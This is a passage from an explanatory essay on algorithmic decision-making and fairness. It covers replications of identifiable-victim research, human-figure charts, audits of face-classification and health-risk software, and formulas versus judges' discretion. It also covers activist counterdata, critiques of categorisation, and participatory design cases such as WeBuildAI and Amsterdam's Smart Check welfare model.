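Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiments with a larger sample and hypothetical money. They found no effect, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as failed. Whether the letter described Rokia or the millions accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts in the original experiment and at most 0.3% in the replication.

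The use of imaginary money probably doesn't explain the failure, though people may treat it differently from real money. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, which found that the effect had also failed to appear in field experiments. The psychologist Gilad Feldman, who worked on the Maier replication, lists three further studies by Moche and Västfjäll, with 1,508 participants in all, that found no overall effect of identifying the victim. Another team repeated an influential experiment comparing one sick child with a group of eight, with 1,835 Americans instead of the original 120 participants. It found that neither the number of children nor their names and pictures made any difference.

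Averages could also hide differences between donors. Czech (2026), summarising research for fundraisers, reports that donors who care little about loyalty can respond better to appeals to abstract principles than to concrete stories. But the general claim that people help a named victim much more than anonymous ones now looks wrong.

The failed replications weaken the idea that seeing a face would make officials care more, but officials may still care too little about large numbers of people. If donors give the same to one child as to several million, they are almost ignoring the several million.

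One technique that did hold up in the Bekkers review is unit asking, in which fundraisers ask donors to think about helping one person before they decide how much to give for many. Nobody seems to have tried this on officials, but Joan's manager could ask himself what he would pay to avoid wrongly stopping one claimant's rent money, then multiply that by the month's 800 errors. If his answer was £50, the total would be £40,000, which he could compare with the cost of checking documents before suspending anyone.

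### Charts that show people

Anthropographics are charts about people meant to arouse compassion or encourage help, often by drawing a human figure for each person instead of a bar. *Showing People Behind Data* (Boy, Pandey and colleagues, 2017) reports seven experiments with human rights data that measured how much hypothetical money people gave after seeing either human figures or ordinary charts, such as pie charts. The two kinds of chart had very similar effects.

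Morais, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Can Anthropographics Promote Prosociality?*, suspected that earlier designs had been too weak. They drew a separate mark for every migrant in a dataset on deaths and survival in 2018, added details about each one, and compared the result with a simple bar chart. Judging by the widths of their confidence intervals, roughly 125 people took part in the first experiment and 780 in the second. In the second, there was a 54% chance that a random person who saw the detailed chart gave more hypothetical money than a random person who saw the bars, where 50% would mean no difference. Even that small effect was uncertain, because the confidence interval just included no difference.

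In *Human-Looking Data Visualizations Don’t Boost Empathy — Yet* (Gossett, 2021), Morais said that human-looking charts might slightly increase empathy but not compassion. Enrico Bertini, who worked on the 2017 experiments, said that what designers had tried so far "fails pretty much consistently".

A silhouette gives the viewer almost no information about the person, so richer displays might do better. Chauvergne, Hachet and colleagues (2026), in *From Statistics to Individuals*, built a virtual-reality chart of women killed in suspected femicides in France in 2022. It starts as a bar chart of the victims' ages. As the viewer zooms in, the bars break up into squares, which turn into life-sized figures. The viewer can then stand among them and read how each woman died. Their user study was qualitative, so it can't show whether the display changes what people do.

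Lee-Robbins and Adar tested something closer to a dashboard with faces. They showed 460 people one of three videos about hunger and displacement in Somalia, each about five and a half minutes long, and let them donate any part of a $2 bonus.

| Video | Average gift |
|---|---|
| Photographs and stories of individual Somalis | $1.02 |
| Charts and statistics | $0.86 |
| Half of each | $0.75 |

Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant. The mixed video may have done badly because it had room for only half of the stories. But Rokia's letter lost its advantage when it also included statistics, even though her story was complete. Neither result is strong alone, and the Rokia experiments have not replicated well, but together they give no reason to expect much from adding individuals' stories to statistics.

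### Feeling more, giving more and deciding better

The experiments measure feelings, donations or both, and critics of aggregation sometimes treat the two as the same. A display can make people feel worse without making them give more. In the original Rokia experiment, the group that gave more than twice as much did not report significantly stronger feelings. Morais, Andrade and Dragicevic cite other findings that empathy does not necessarily lead people to help.

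The size of gifts to one charity doesn't measure whether people decide better, which might mean reducing harm across everyone affected or sharing money more fairly. Verma, Morais and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring this in three online experiments. They asked people to split money between two fictional programmes that served different communities, and varied whether a tool presented the communities as groups or as individuals. Presenting them as groups led people to divide the money unfairly, and presenting them as individuals seemed to reduce this.

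Suppose a donor has $4,000 to split between a programme that serves 30 people and one that serves 10. A donor who sees two programmes may give each $2,000, or about $67 a person in the larger one and $200 in the smaller. A donor who sees 40 people is more likely to give each person $100. This is good evidence that seeing individuals can improve a decision, but the improvement comes from counting the people and doesn't depend on knowing their names.

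Showing individuals can also turn people against them. Small and colleagues mention an experiment in which people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an anonymous one, and so punished the identified one more harshly. Lee-Robbins and Adar cite work on obesity in which showing particular people reduced support. The public often blames individuals for obesity, much as it blames benefit claimants. If the agency's report included a photograph of one real cheat, the manager might lower the cutoff and suspend more people like Joan.

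Careful thought may do more than sympathy for people whom the public dislikes. In a 2002 study that Small and colleagues describe, participants decided whether people with AIDS deserved subsidised drugs. When researchers distracted them, participants gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness. Without the distraction, liberals helped blamed and blameless patients equally, while conservatives still gave less help to those they blamed.

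### The people who build and run systems

Hardly any research tests whether seeing affected people changes what designers and operators of algorithms do. Designers sometimes use personas, which are invented profiles of typical users, and campaigners bring photographs and testimony to officials. But there seems to be no good experiment on whether any of this changes which model a team chooses, where a manager sets a threshold or how often a caseworker overrides a score.

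The closest evidence is a 1990 study of doctors by the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky, cited in *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity*. The study found that doctors decide differently about one patient than about patients in general. They were more likely to recommend an inexpensive extra test, or a visit in person instead of a phone call, when thinking about an individual. A policy for all such patients is only a set of decisions about individuals, so the doctors' two answers were inconsistent. The study doesn't show which answer was better, since extra tests and visits use time that other patients need.

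Joan's investigator is like a doctor with a patient, and her manager is like someone writing policy. If managers resemble doctors, one who read a few files might choose a gentler procedure. But a manager differs from both doctors and donors. He isn't spending his own money, he has targets to meet, and he makes the same decision every month, so a story that moves him in January may have no effect by June. We can therefore infer little about him from the failure of the Rokia experiments to replicate.

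A researcher could test this inexpensively by giving 300 benefit managers the same error table and asking them to set the cutoff and decide whether to stop payments before or after checking documents. A hundred managers would get only the table, another hundred would also read Joan's account, and the rest would instead read one extra sentence saying that people wrongly flagged typically go several weeks without rent money. If Joan's account changed decisions no more than the sentence did, the managers had lacked information, and her story would add little beyond it. The researcher should also repeat the test a few months later.

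### The argument against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling other people's pain is a poor guide to helping them. By empathy he means sharing what another person seems to feel, as distinct from compassion, which is caring about people without sharing their feelings. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it draws our attention to one person, usually someone nearby, attractive or similar to us, and away from everyone else. He also argues that it is insensitive to the number of people affected.

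One of his examples is a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed treatment more. Most participants asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, while most of those asked to stay objective did not.

Donations sometimes follow the same pattern. In 1987 the public sent more than $700,000 for "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. Loewenstein and Small note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans gave so much blood that a large surplus went to waste, although demand had not risen.

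Sympathy for Joan could go wrong in a similar way. Her manager might restore her money but leave the cutoff alone, so that another 800 people would lose theirs next month. Or he might be upset enough to scrap the software and have investigators pick 1,000 claims at random. They would find far fewer overpayments and wrongly flag about 980 people instead of 800.

Small and colleagues partly defend sympathy for individuals. The money given for Baby Jessica could have saved more lives elsewhere, but most of it might never have been donated without her, so sympathy could be a "second best" arrangement that produces more help overall. The failed replications weaken this defence, because it assumes that a named victim raises more money. The defence also doesn't fit an agency with a fixed number of investigators, where time spent on one claimant is taken from others.

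Other psychologists think that Bloom treats the limits of empathy as more fixed than they are. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne reported in 2011 that compassion faded with larger numbers of victims when people expected a request for money, but not when they expected none. If people hold back their feelings to avoid giving money, changing how much they expect to be asked for might help. Like many findings in this area, this one needs a large replication.

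The best reply to Bloom is that his examples mostly concern people who already know what the harm is. Batson's participants knew that every child on the list was ill. Joan's manager may not know that a two-week suspension can mean missed rent, and he could learn this by trying to see the month from her side. Bloom accepts that understanding other people is useful and objects only to being guided by their feelings. A manager who understood Joan's month could order investigators to check documents before stopping anyone's money, which would help all 800.

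## What statistics show that single cases cannot

Joan's manager can help all 800 wrongly flagged claimants only if someone has counted them. Counting can also reveal harms that nobody would find by studying one person, however closely.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a bank for loans, and all of them would repay. The bank refuses 100 of the men and 200 of the women. If it had refused women at the same rate as men, about 100 more women would have loans, but nobody can say which ones. Each refused woman has a letter giving a plausible reason, such as a short credit history, and some of the refused men were given the same reason. A journalist could interview all 200 women without finding one who can prove discrimination. But a gap this large would almost never arise by chance, so the difference in refusal rates is good evidence that something in the bank's method works against women,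 though it doesn't show what.

### Faces that software mislabelled

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, looked for a pattern of this kind in software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels faces as male or female. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker".

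| Share of faces mislabelled, 2017 | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but between 61% and 72% of the errors. Reporting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have hidden much of this disparity. Microsoft's software failed on 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but on 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

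An older test set released by the US government would have hidden even more, because 59% of the people in it were lighter-skinned men. With the error rates in the table, IBM's software would have been right about 95% of the time on that mix, instead of 88%.

If the software labelled one woman a man, she and the company could both have blamed the lighting. But IBM's product labelled about 94 of the 270 darker-skinned women as men, and about one of the 385 lighter-skinned men as a woman. To rule out differences in photo quality, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent and showed people of many skin types. In that group, Microsoft's software mislabelled 24% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Skin colour may not be the whole cause, since the training pictures may also have lacked some face shapes and styles of dress. The audit tested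 how software labels faces, which is a different task from the face matching that led to Robert Williams's arrest.

In 2019 Raji and Buolamwini published a second audit that used the same portraits. The three companies in the first audit had updated their software, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, mislabelled 31% and 23% of these women. This suggests that bad publicity pushed the named companies to act, although they might have improved anyway.

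### Patients who were sicker than their scores

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses one widely used tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, together with their medical records and costs.

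The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. The software predicted a patient's medical costs for the coming year as a stand-in for need, without using race. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Poverty, distance and mistrust of doctors can all keep sick people from getting care, which lowers their recorded costs.

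An average can hide a harm if it measures the wrong thing. An auditor who checked only the software's cost predictions would have called it fair, because at the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The bias appeared when the researchers instead compared how sick the patients were.

The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients on both sides were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

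A Black patient with five chronic conditions and a score just below the cutoff could not have known that a white patient with four was above it, and a doctor who sees a few patients at a time has nothing to compare them with. Doctors still had a chance to correct the bias case by case, because the hospital asked them to consider enrolling every patient above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking the patients a model expected to be sickest would have made it 26.9%. Administrative rules about who could enrol may explain some of the shortfall, but Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors undid only a small part of the bias.

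The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as costs, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84%.

### Formulas against experts

The doctors' small correction fits a long line of research on whether experts predict better than formulas. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two on questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, when both had the same information. The formulas were seldom worse and often better. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners a point for each of 21 favourable facts,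 such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Later reviews had similar results. In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons of formulas with experts. The formula was clearly more accurate in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the expert was clearly more accurate in about 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, the corresponding figures were 52%, 38% and 10%.

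Recht thinks this result follows almost automatically from judging predictions by their average. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A formula that predicts "won't reoffend" for everyone is right 70 times. An expert who knows the 30% rate and picks 30 men no better than chance will, on average, be right about 9 of those men and 49 of the other 70, for a total of 58. She beats the formula only if more than half of the men she picks reoffend. For example, if she picks ten and six reoffend, she is right 72 times.

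Meehl accepted that experts sometimes know something the formula leaves out. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows he has a broken leg this Friday should ignore the 90%. Meehl's answer was to count how often experts are right when they say a case is different.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and often overrode it. By law the judges could consider only whether a defendant would miss court or get arrested again, so they could not defend an override as mercy or punishment. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned cases more or less at random, and some judges released more people than others. The researchers could therefore use the outcomes of people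 released by lenient judges to estimate what similar people jailed by strict judges would have done.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done while releasing the same number of people. For nearly 70% of them, tossing a coin would have worked better than their overrides. The other 10% beat the algorithm. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race.

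The weaker judges also apparently overreacted to striking cases. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on bail, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Attention to the individual can also introduce bias. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of sentencing in Virginia in which Black defendants tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. The review also covers a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges gave too much weight to the current charge, jailing low-risk people accused of serious offences and releasing high-risk people accused of minor ones. The researchers estimated that a machine-learning model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to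 24.7% with no more people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime.

A formula can also do worse than a human judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation of a widely used tool that scores nine facts, mainly criminal history and age. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the tool in every case would have been worse, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.

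These results can all be right, since Kleinberg and colleagues built a detailed model from local data, while the Wisconsin tool adds up a few points. The Wisconsin evidence is firmer because it comes from an experiment, whereas the other two studies had to estimate what people in jail would have done if released. However, it covers only one county. Overall, the research does not support the idea that looking closely at a person usually produces fewer mistakes. Officials who want to replace a formula with case-by-case judgement should have to show that their own staff do better.

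### What else a person is owed

A defender of individual judgement can reply that officials owe people more than accuracy. Recht argues similarly that choosing to score decisions by their average more or less guarantees that the formula will win, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits the score leaves out. He adds that the people affected by a decision care more about its effect on the individual than its effect on the average.

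This is true of someone who has already lost a benefit, but it is less clear for people who don't yet know how they will fare. If software wrongly jails 80 people in 1,000 and a judge who listens to everyone wrongly jails 100, each of the 1,000 has a reason to prefer the software, since being listened to does little for the 20 additional people the judge wrongly jails.

Judges still have duties to defendants even if software makes fewer mistakes than they do. A defendant can reasonably want to know why she is in jail, and to answer the charge before anyone locks her up. She may also want the judge to consider that she has a baby at home, which doesn't affect whether she will turn up in court but makes jailing her worse. The judge can do all this and still leave the prediction to the software.

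### Counting as protest

Activists have long used statistics to expose problems that institutions would rather ignore. Researchers call these figures counterdata, meaning data that people collect or rework to challenge an official account or fill a gap in it.

The American journalist Ida B. Wells began writing about lynching after a white mob in Memphis murdered her friend Thomas Moss and two other Black men in March 1892. Moss ran a grocery that competed with a white man's shop. White Southerners commonly defended lynching as punishment for rape, and Moss's case showed only that this was sometimes false. In a pamphlet that year, Wells used the *Chicago Tribune*'s count of 728 Black people lynched over eight years and pointed out that mobs had accused only about a third of them of rape. The *Tribune* was a white newspaper, so her opponents could hardly accuse it of favouring her. In *The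 Red Record* (1895), she printed names, dates and places as well as totals.

W. E. B. Du Bois, a sociologist at Atlanta University, used statistics to counter the false claim that Black Americans had made no progress since slavery. For the Paris Exposition of 1900, he and his students drew about 60 charts of Black life in Georgia and the United States, covering subjects such as literacy, occupations and the land that Black Georgians owned. The exhibit also included hundreds of photographs of Black Georgians. A visitor who believed the claim could have dismissed a photograph of one prosperous family as unusual, but the rising totals in the charts were harder to dismiss.

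In *Counting Feminicide* (2024), the data scholar Catherine D'Ignazio studies activists across the Americas who record gender-related killings of women and girls. Governments often count these killings poorly or not at all, so the activists search news reports and enter each one by hand. Many keep the victim's name and story beside the total. María Salguero's map of feminicides in Mexico is called *Yo te nombro* ("I name you"). These records come close to the dashboards that Raji wanted, except that the activists make them themselves.

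Collecting statistics on discrimination can be grim work for people who already know it happens. Rahman, in *Can data ever know who we really are?*, says that disabled people, queer people and people from lower castes could have told many stories of discrimination without statistics. They collect data because officials pay more attention to numbers than to stories. Rahman accepts that data from volunteers are not representative. A collection of Indian women's experiences of reporting sexual violence to the police can't show what share of women the police mistreat, but it can support a demand for better police work, much as the registers of algorithmic harm can prove that a harm occurs.

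### Doubts about counting more people

In *Terms of inclusion* (2020), Hoffmann criticizes the obvious remedy for a dataset that leaves people out, which is to add them. After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft announced that its software had improved across skin tones, and IBM released a large set of faces balanced by skin tone, gender and age. Hoffmann objects that such responses treat every harm as a fault to fix in the next version, which leaves almost no room to argue that a company should not collect the data or build the product at all. They also treat the companies that caused the problem as the only ones qualified to solve it, and earn them praise and more data. In one case, according to Hoffmann, someone paid low-wage workers to photograph homeless people and students without explaining why, to make a face dataset more diverse.

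Past uses of censuses give a stronger reason to worry about being counted. Hoffmann mentions the special censuses that the US government used to prepare for forcing the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee from their land, and the census data that helped it intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. A less complete census would have made the internment harder.

The objection is strongest where the product itself is a threat. More accurate face recognition would have spared Williams, but it would also make it easier for police to follow everyone. The objection is weak for the hospital software, because sick Black patients wanted the extra nurses and needed their illnesses counted properly to get them. Audits also don't always lead only to better versions of a product. In 2020 IBM said it would stop working on face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell it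 to the police, but these announcements came during protests against police violence, and the audits may have played a small part.

Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, goes further in Real Life's *Counting the Countless*. Writing as a trans person, Keyes argues that the harm begins with the categories. A survey may let people describe their gender in their own words, but an analyst who wants percentages must then decide whether "bigender" and "nonbinary" go in the same group, and whether trans women count as women. People who change their name and gender must also persuade a doctor, a government office, a bank and a phone company, each of which then holds a record that they are trans. Keyes jokes about the usual remedy, which is to collect more data. If a health insurer judges customers by the food they buy, and its software has no data on purchases at a small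 corner shop, the insurer will offer to put a sensor there.

Keyes applies this to *Gender Shades*. Software that sorts faces into male and female has no right answer for someone who is neither, so a more varied set of faces can't fix it. Buolamwini and Gebru had called the two labels a reductionist view of gender, but they had to use them because calculating an error rate requires a correct answer for each face. They assigned the labels based on names, titles and appearance. They would have labeled a nonbinary member of parliament male or female, and counted the software as correct whenever it chose the same label.

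Every error table in this field has this limit, even when it is broken down into smaller groups. But Keyes's proposal to refuse to take part in such systems where possible also has a drawback. The essay cites the much higher rate of suicide and self-harm among trans people, which nobody could know unless trans people had agreed to be counted. Keyes doesn't reject all data science, and hopes for a kind in which people control their own data. Counts that activists run are probably the nearest thing to it, but even they need categories, because someone has to decide whether a particular killing was a feminicide.

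### Which harms need totals and which need cases

| Harm | What reveals it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lender refuses women more often than equally reliable men | Totals | No refused woman can tell whether she is one of the extra refusals |
| Software treats low spending as good health | Totals, measured by illness | Each score looks plausible, and the costs match the predictions |
| A judge lengthens one sentence after reading a score | The case | The total time served barely changes, and only the judge can say why he did it |
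| A form has no answer that is true of the person | The case | The error table assumes that one of the answers is right |
| Police arrest the wrong man after a face match | Both | His case shows how the police went wrong, and a count of searches shows how often |
| A government does not record why men kill women | Both | Relatives and news reports supply the facts, and the total shows that the killings are not isolated |

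When both statistics and individual cases are necessary, the case often has to come first. If Joan complains that being paid every four weeks made her look dishonest, her agency can check whether her case is unusual. Suppose that 2,000 of its 19,600 correctly paid claimants are paid every four weeks, and that they received 300 of the 800 wrong flags. Their false positive rate would be 15%, compared with about 3% for everyone else. The agency could then stop the software from treating two paydays in one month as a mismatch, which would also help claimants who never thought to complain.

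## Involving affected people in system design

Joan could complain only after her agency had stopped her money. A cleaner at an early planning meeting could have told the analysts that people paid every four weeks get two paydays in one month every year. The sociologist Helen Kennedy argues in *Living with Data* that critics need this kind of everyday knowledge too, because without it their ideas of a fairer system come only from experts and activists.

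### Who takes part, and with what power

Designers have several established ways to involve people before a system goes live.

| Method | Who takes part | When | Power of affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory design | Future users, alongside designers | From first plans to prototypes | They share control, at least in principle |
| Design justice | Communities that a system may harm, with designers in support | Before anyone decides to build | They lead, and may decide against building |
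| Value sensitive design | Designers, who consult users and others affected | Throughout design | They state their values, and designers make the trade-offs |
| Impact assessment | Officials and experts, sometimes with affected groups | Before launch | Usually advice only |
| Hazard analysis | Staff who know the process, with safety or fairness experts | While the organisation writes its requirements | Their views are one source among several |

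Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way for workers to help plan their own jobs and tools. In the 1980s, typographers in a project called UTOPIA worked with computer scientists on page-layout software, testing ideas on mock-ups before the software was built. A union backed the typographers, but benefit claimants seldom have support that strong, so the method may work less well when a welfare agency uses it.

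In *Design Justice* (2020), Sasha Costanza-Chock argues that the people whom existing designs harm should lead the work, with professional designers helping them. At an airport body scanner, for example, an officer presses a button for male or female, and the machine flags any part of the body that departs from the expected shape, so it regularly flags trans travellers like Costanza-Chock. If trans travellers had led the design, they could have questioned the two buttons before anyone built the machine.

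Value sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and others developed in the 1990s, considers "indirect stakeholders" as well as users. Joan is an indirect stakeholder because investigators use the software and she only feels its effects. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) mentions the complaint that including indirect stakeholders makes the design process unmanageably large. For example, nearly everyone is an indirect stakeholder in a tax system.

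European data protection law requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment, a study of a system's likely effects, before they use personal data in risky ways. They must also ask the people concerned for their views "where appropriate", though the organisations themselves initially decide when that is.

Hazard analysis comes from safety engineering, where analysts list the conditions that could lead to an accident and rate each one by severity and likelihood. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapt it to unfair treatment. Staff and fairness experts map a process step by step, identify where unfairness could arise, and trace how it could spread to later steps. They rate the impact on a scale from "none" to "critical", rate the likelihood, and propose changes to the process. At Joan's agency, the step that compares one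 month's pay with average earnings would get a high impact rating because it can cost people their rent money, and a high likelihood rating because it goes wrong every year for everyone paid every four weeks.

Broccia and colleagues tried the method on recruitment at a machinery company and a university. They found hazards in up to 27% of the elements of a process. The staff involved agreed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the proposed remedies were suitable. Two of the remedies, independent review and decisions by more than one person, could also be used in other organisations. The results show that employers find the method useful. They do not show that it made hiring fairer or that rejected applicants would have listed the same hazards.

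*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 projects in which affected people or frontline workers had a documented way to influence an AI system. They mostly took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in developing or training the model. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, so the map probably misses many projects elsewhere. But if the pattern holds more widely, people like Joan are more likely to discuss what a fraud system is for than to help choose its features or its cutoff.

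### A food charity's allocation rule

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit et al., 2019) describes an exception, in which the people affected built the rule themselves. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to recipient organisations such as shelters and food pantries. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations and tended to choose convenient recipients, so 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would share the food more fairly, but its staff did not know how to weigh need against driving distance.

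Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions that showed two invented recipients and asked which should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, number of clients, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, and recent donations. From these answers, the researchers estimated how much weight $\beta_j$ the participant gave to each fact $x_j$:

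$$\text{value of a recipient} = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$$

The calculation assumes that people judge this value with some random error, so they may answer inconsistently when two recipients are nearly equal.

In another session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to each fact. They then compared their rules with a model that the computer had fitted to their answers, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better matched their views. Of the 15 who got this far, ten chose the fitted model. One man chose his own rule, although it predicted only 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles, not a series of single cases.

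The format of the researchers' questions also affected the answers. When one of the charity's staff wrote a rule, she favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she compared two recipients, she thought about daily logistics and favoured short trips. She eventually chose the model that reflected her comparisons. Agencies that ask claimants what they want should expect the answers to depend partly on how they ask.

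For each donation, all 23 models rank the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three possible recipients, each vote gives two points to the first choice, one to the second and none to the third. On average, participants gave 46 of every 100 votes to the charity's staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. There were only three staff members, so each one's model counted about five times as much as the model of someone from a recipient organisation.

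Suppose the staff rank a nearby shelter first, a school club second and a distant pantry third, and everyone else ranks them in the opposite order. The pantry wins with 108 points, against 100 for the club and 92 for the shelter. If the donors switch to the staff's ranking, the shelter wins with 114 points. In practice, the software shows a dispatcher the top twelve recipients with their scores and each group's ranking, and the dispatcher decides.

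The researchers then reran 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. *WeBuildAI* measures inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all. It was 68 under the dispatchers, 42 under the new rule and 32 under random choice. Under the new rule, the less favoured half of recipients got about 20% of donations, up from about 5%. The typical recipient's neighbourhood was poorer, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

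These are good results, but they don't show that participation produced them. The comparison was with overworked dispatchers and with random choice. Engineers working alone might also have beaten the dispatchers by scoring recipients on need and distance. A better test would include a comparison with a rule that the researchers wrote alone. The figures also come from a simulation, which assumes that pantries always have room for the food and volunteers never decline a long drive.

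The evidence that the organisation learned from participation is stronger. A staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, because the ones who complained did. The volunteers' models showed a wide range of priorities, and she began to doubt her assumption. Every participant said the process made the rule seem fairer, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

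None of the clients who eat the food took part in designing the system, although the project was more participatory than others of its kind. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at shelters and pantries spoke on their behalf. The researchers planned to include clients later. Their explanation is reasonable, but the people who did take part had an average household income of $65,700.

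### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers already made these selections, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

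In autumn 2021, the developers presented the plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city. After two more meetings, the council told the city in March 2022 to stop. The city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam lists the council's objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat facts such as age as signs of risk, and disproportionate to process every applicant's personal data to find a few irregular claims when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

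The developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate, leaving 15, and carried on. They had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and now had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
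|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those whose applications needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first two measures and Dutch applicants worse by the third. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To do this, it gave less weight in training to past cases of applicants with non-Western nationality who had made serious errors, and more weight to cases of those who had made none. It did the opposite for applicants with Western nationality. This nearly closed the gap on the test data, but Lighthouse found that it also widened a gap the city had not looked at,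 between parents and other applicants.

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the original bias. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and these were about as likely as before to find a real problem. Lighthouse thinks the cutoff was too low. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the reversed bias.

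The city gives a more favourable account, saying that the model appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false positives, although the tests for bias were inconclusive. According to Lighthouse, the model replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The pilot's 1,600 applications were also too few to settle whether the model was biased. If they had come from 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 100 of the men, a 22% gap would mean it had wrongly flagged 122 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

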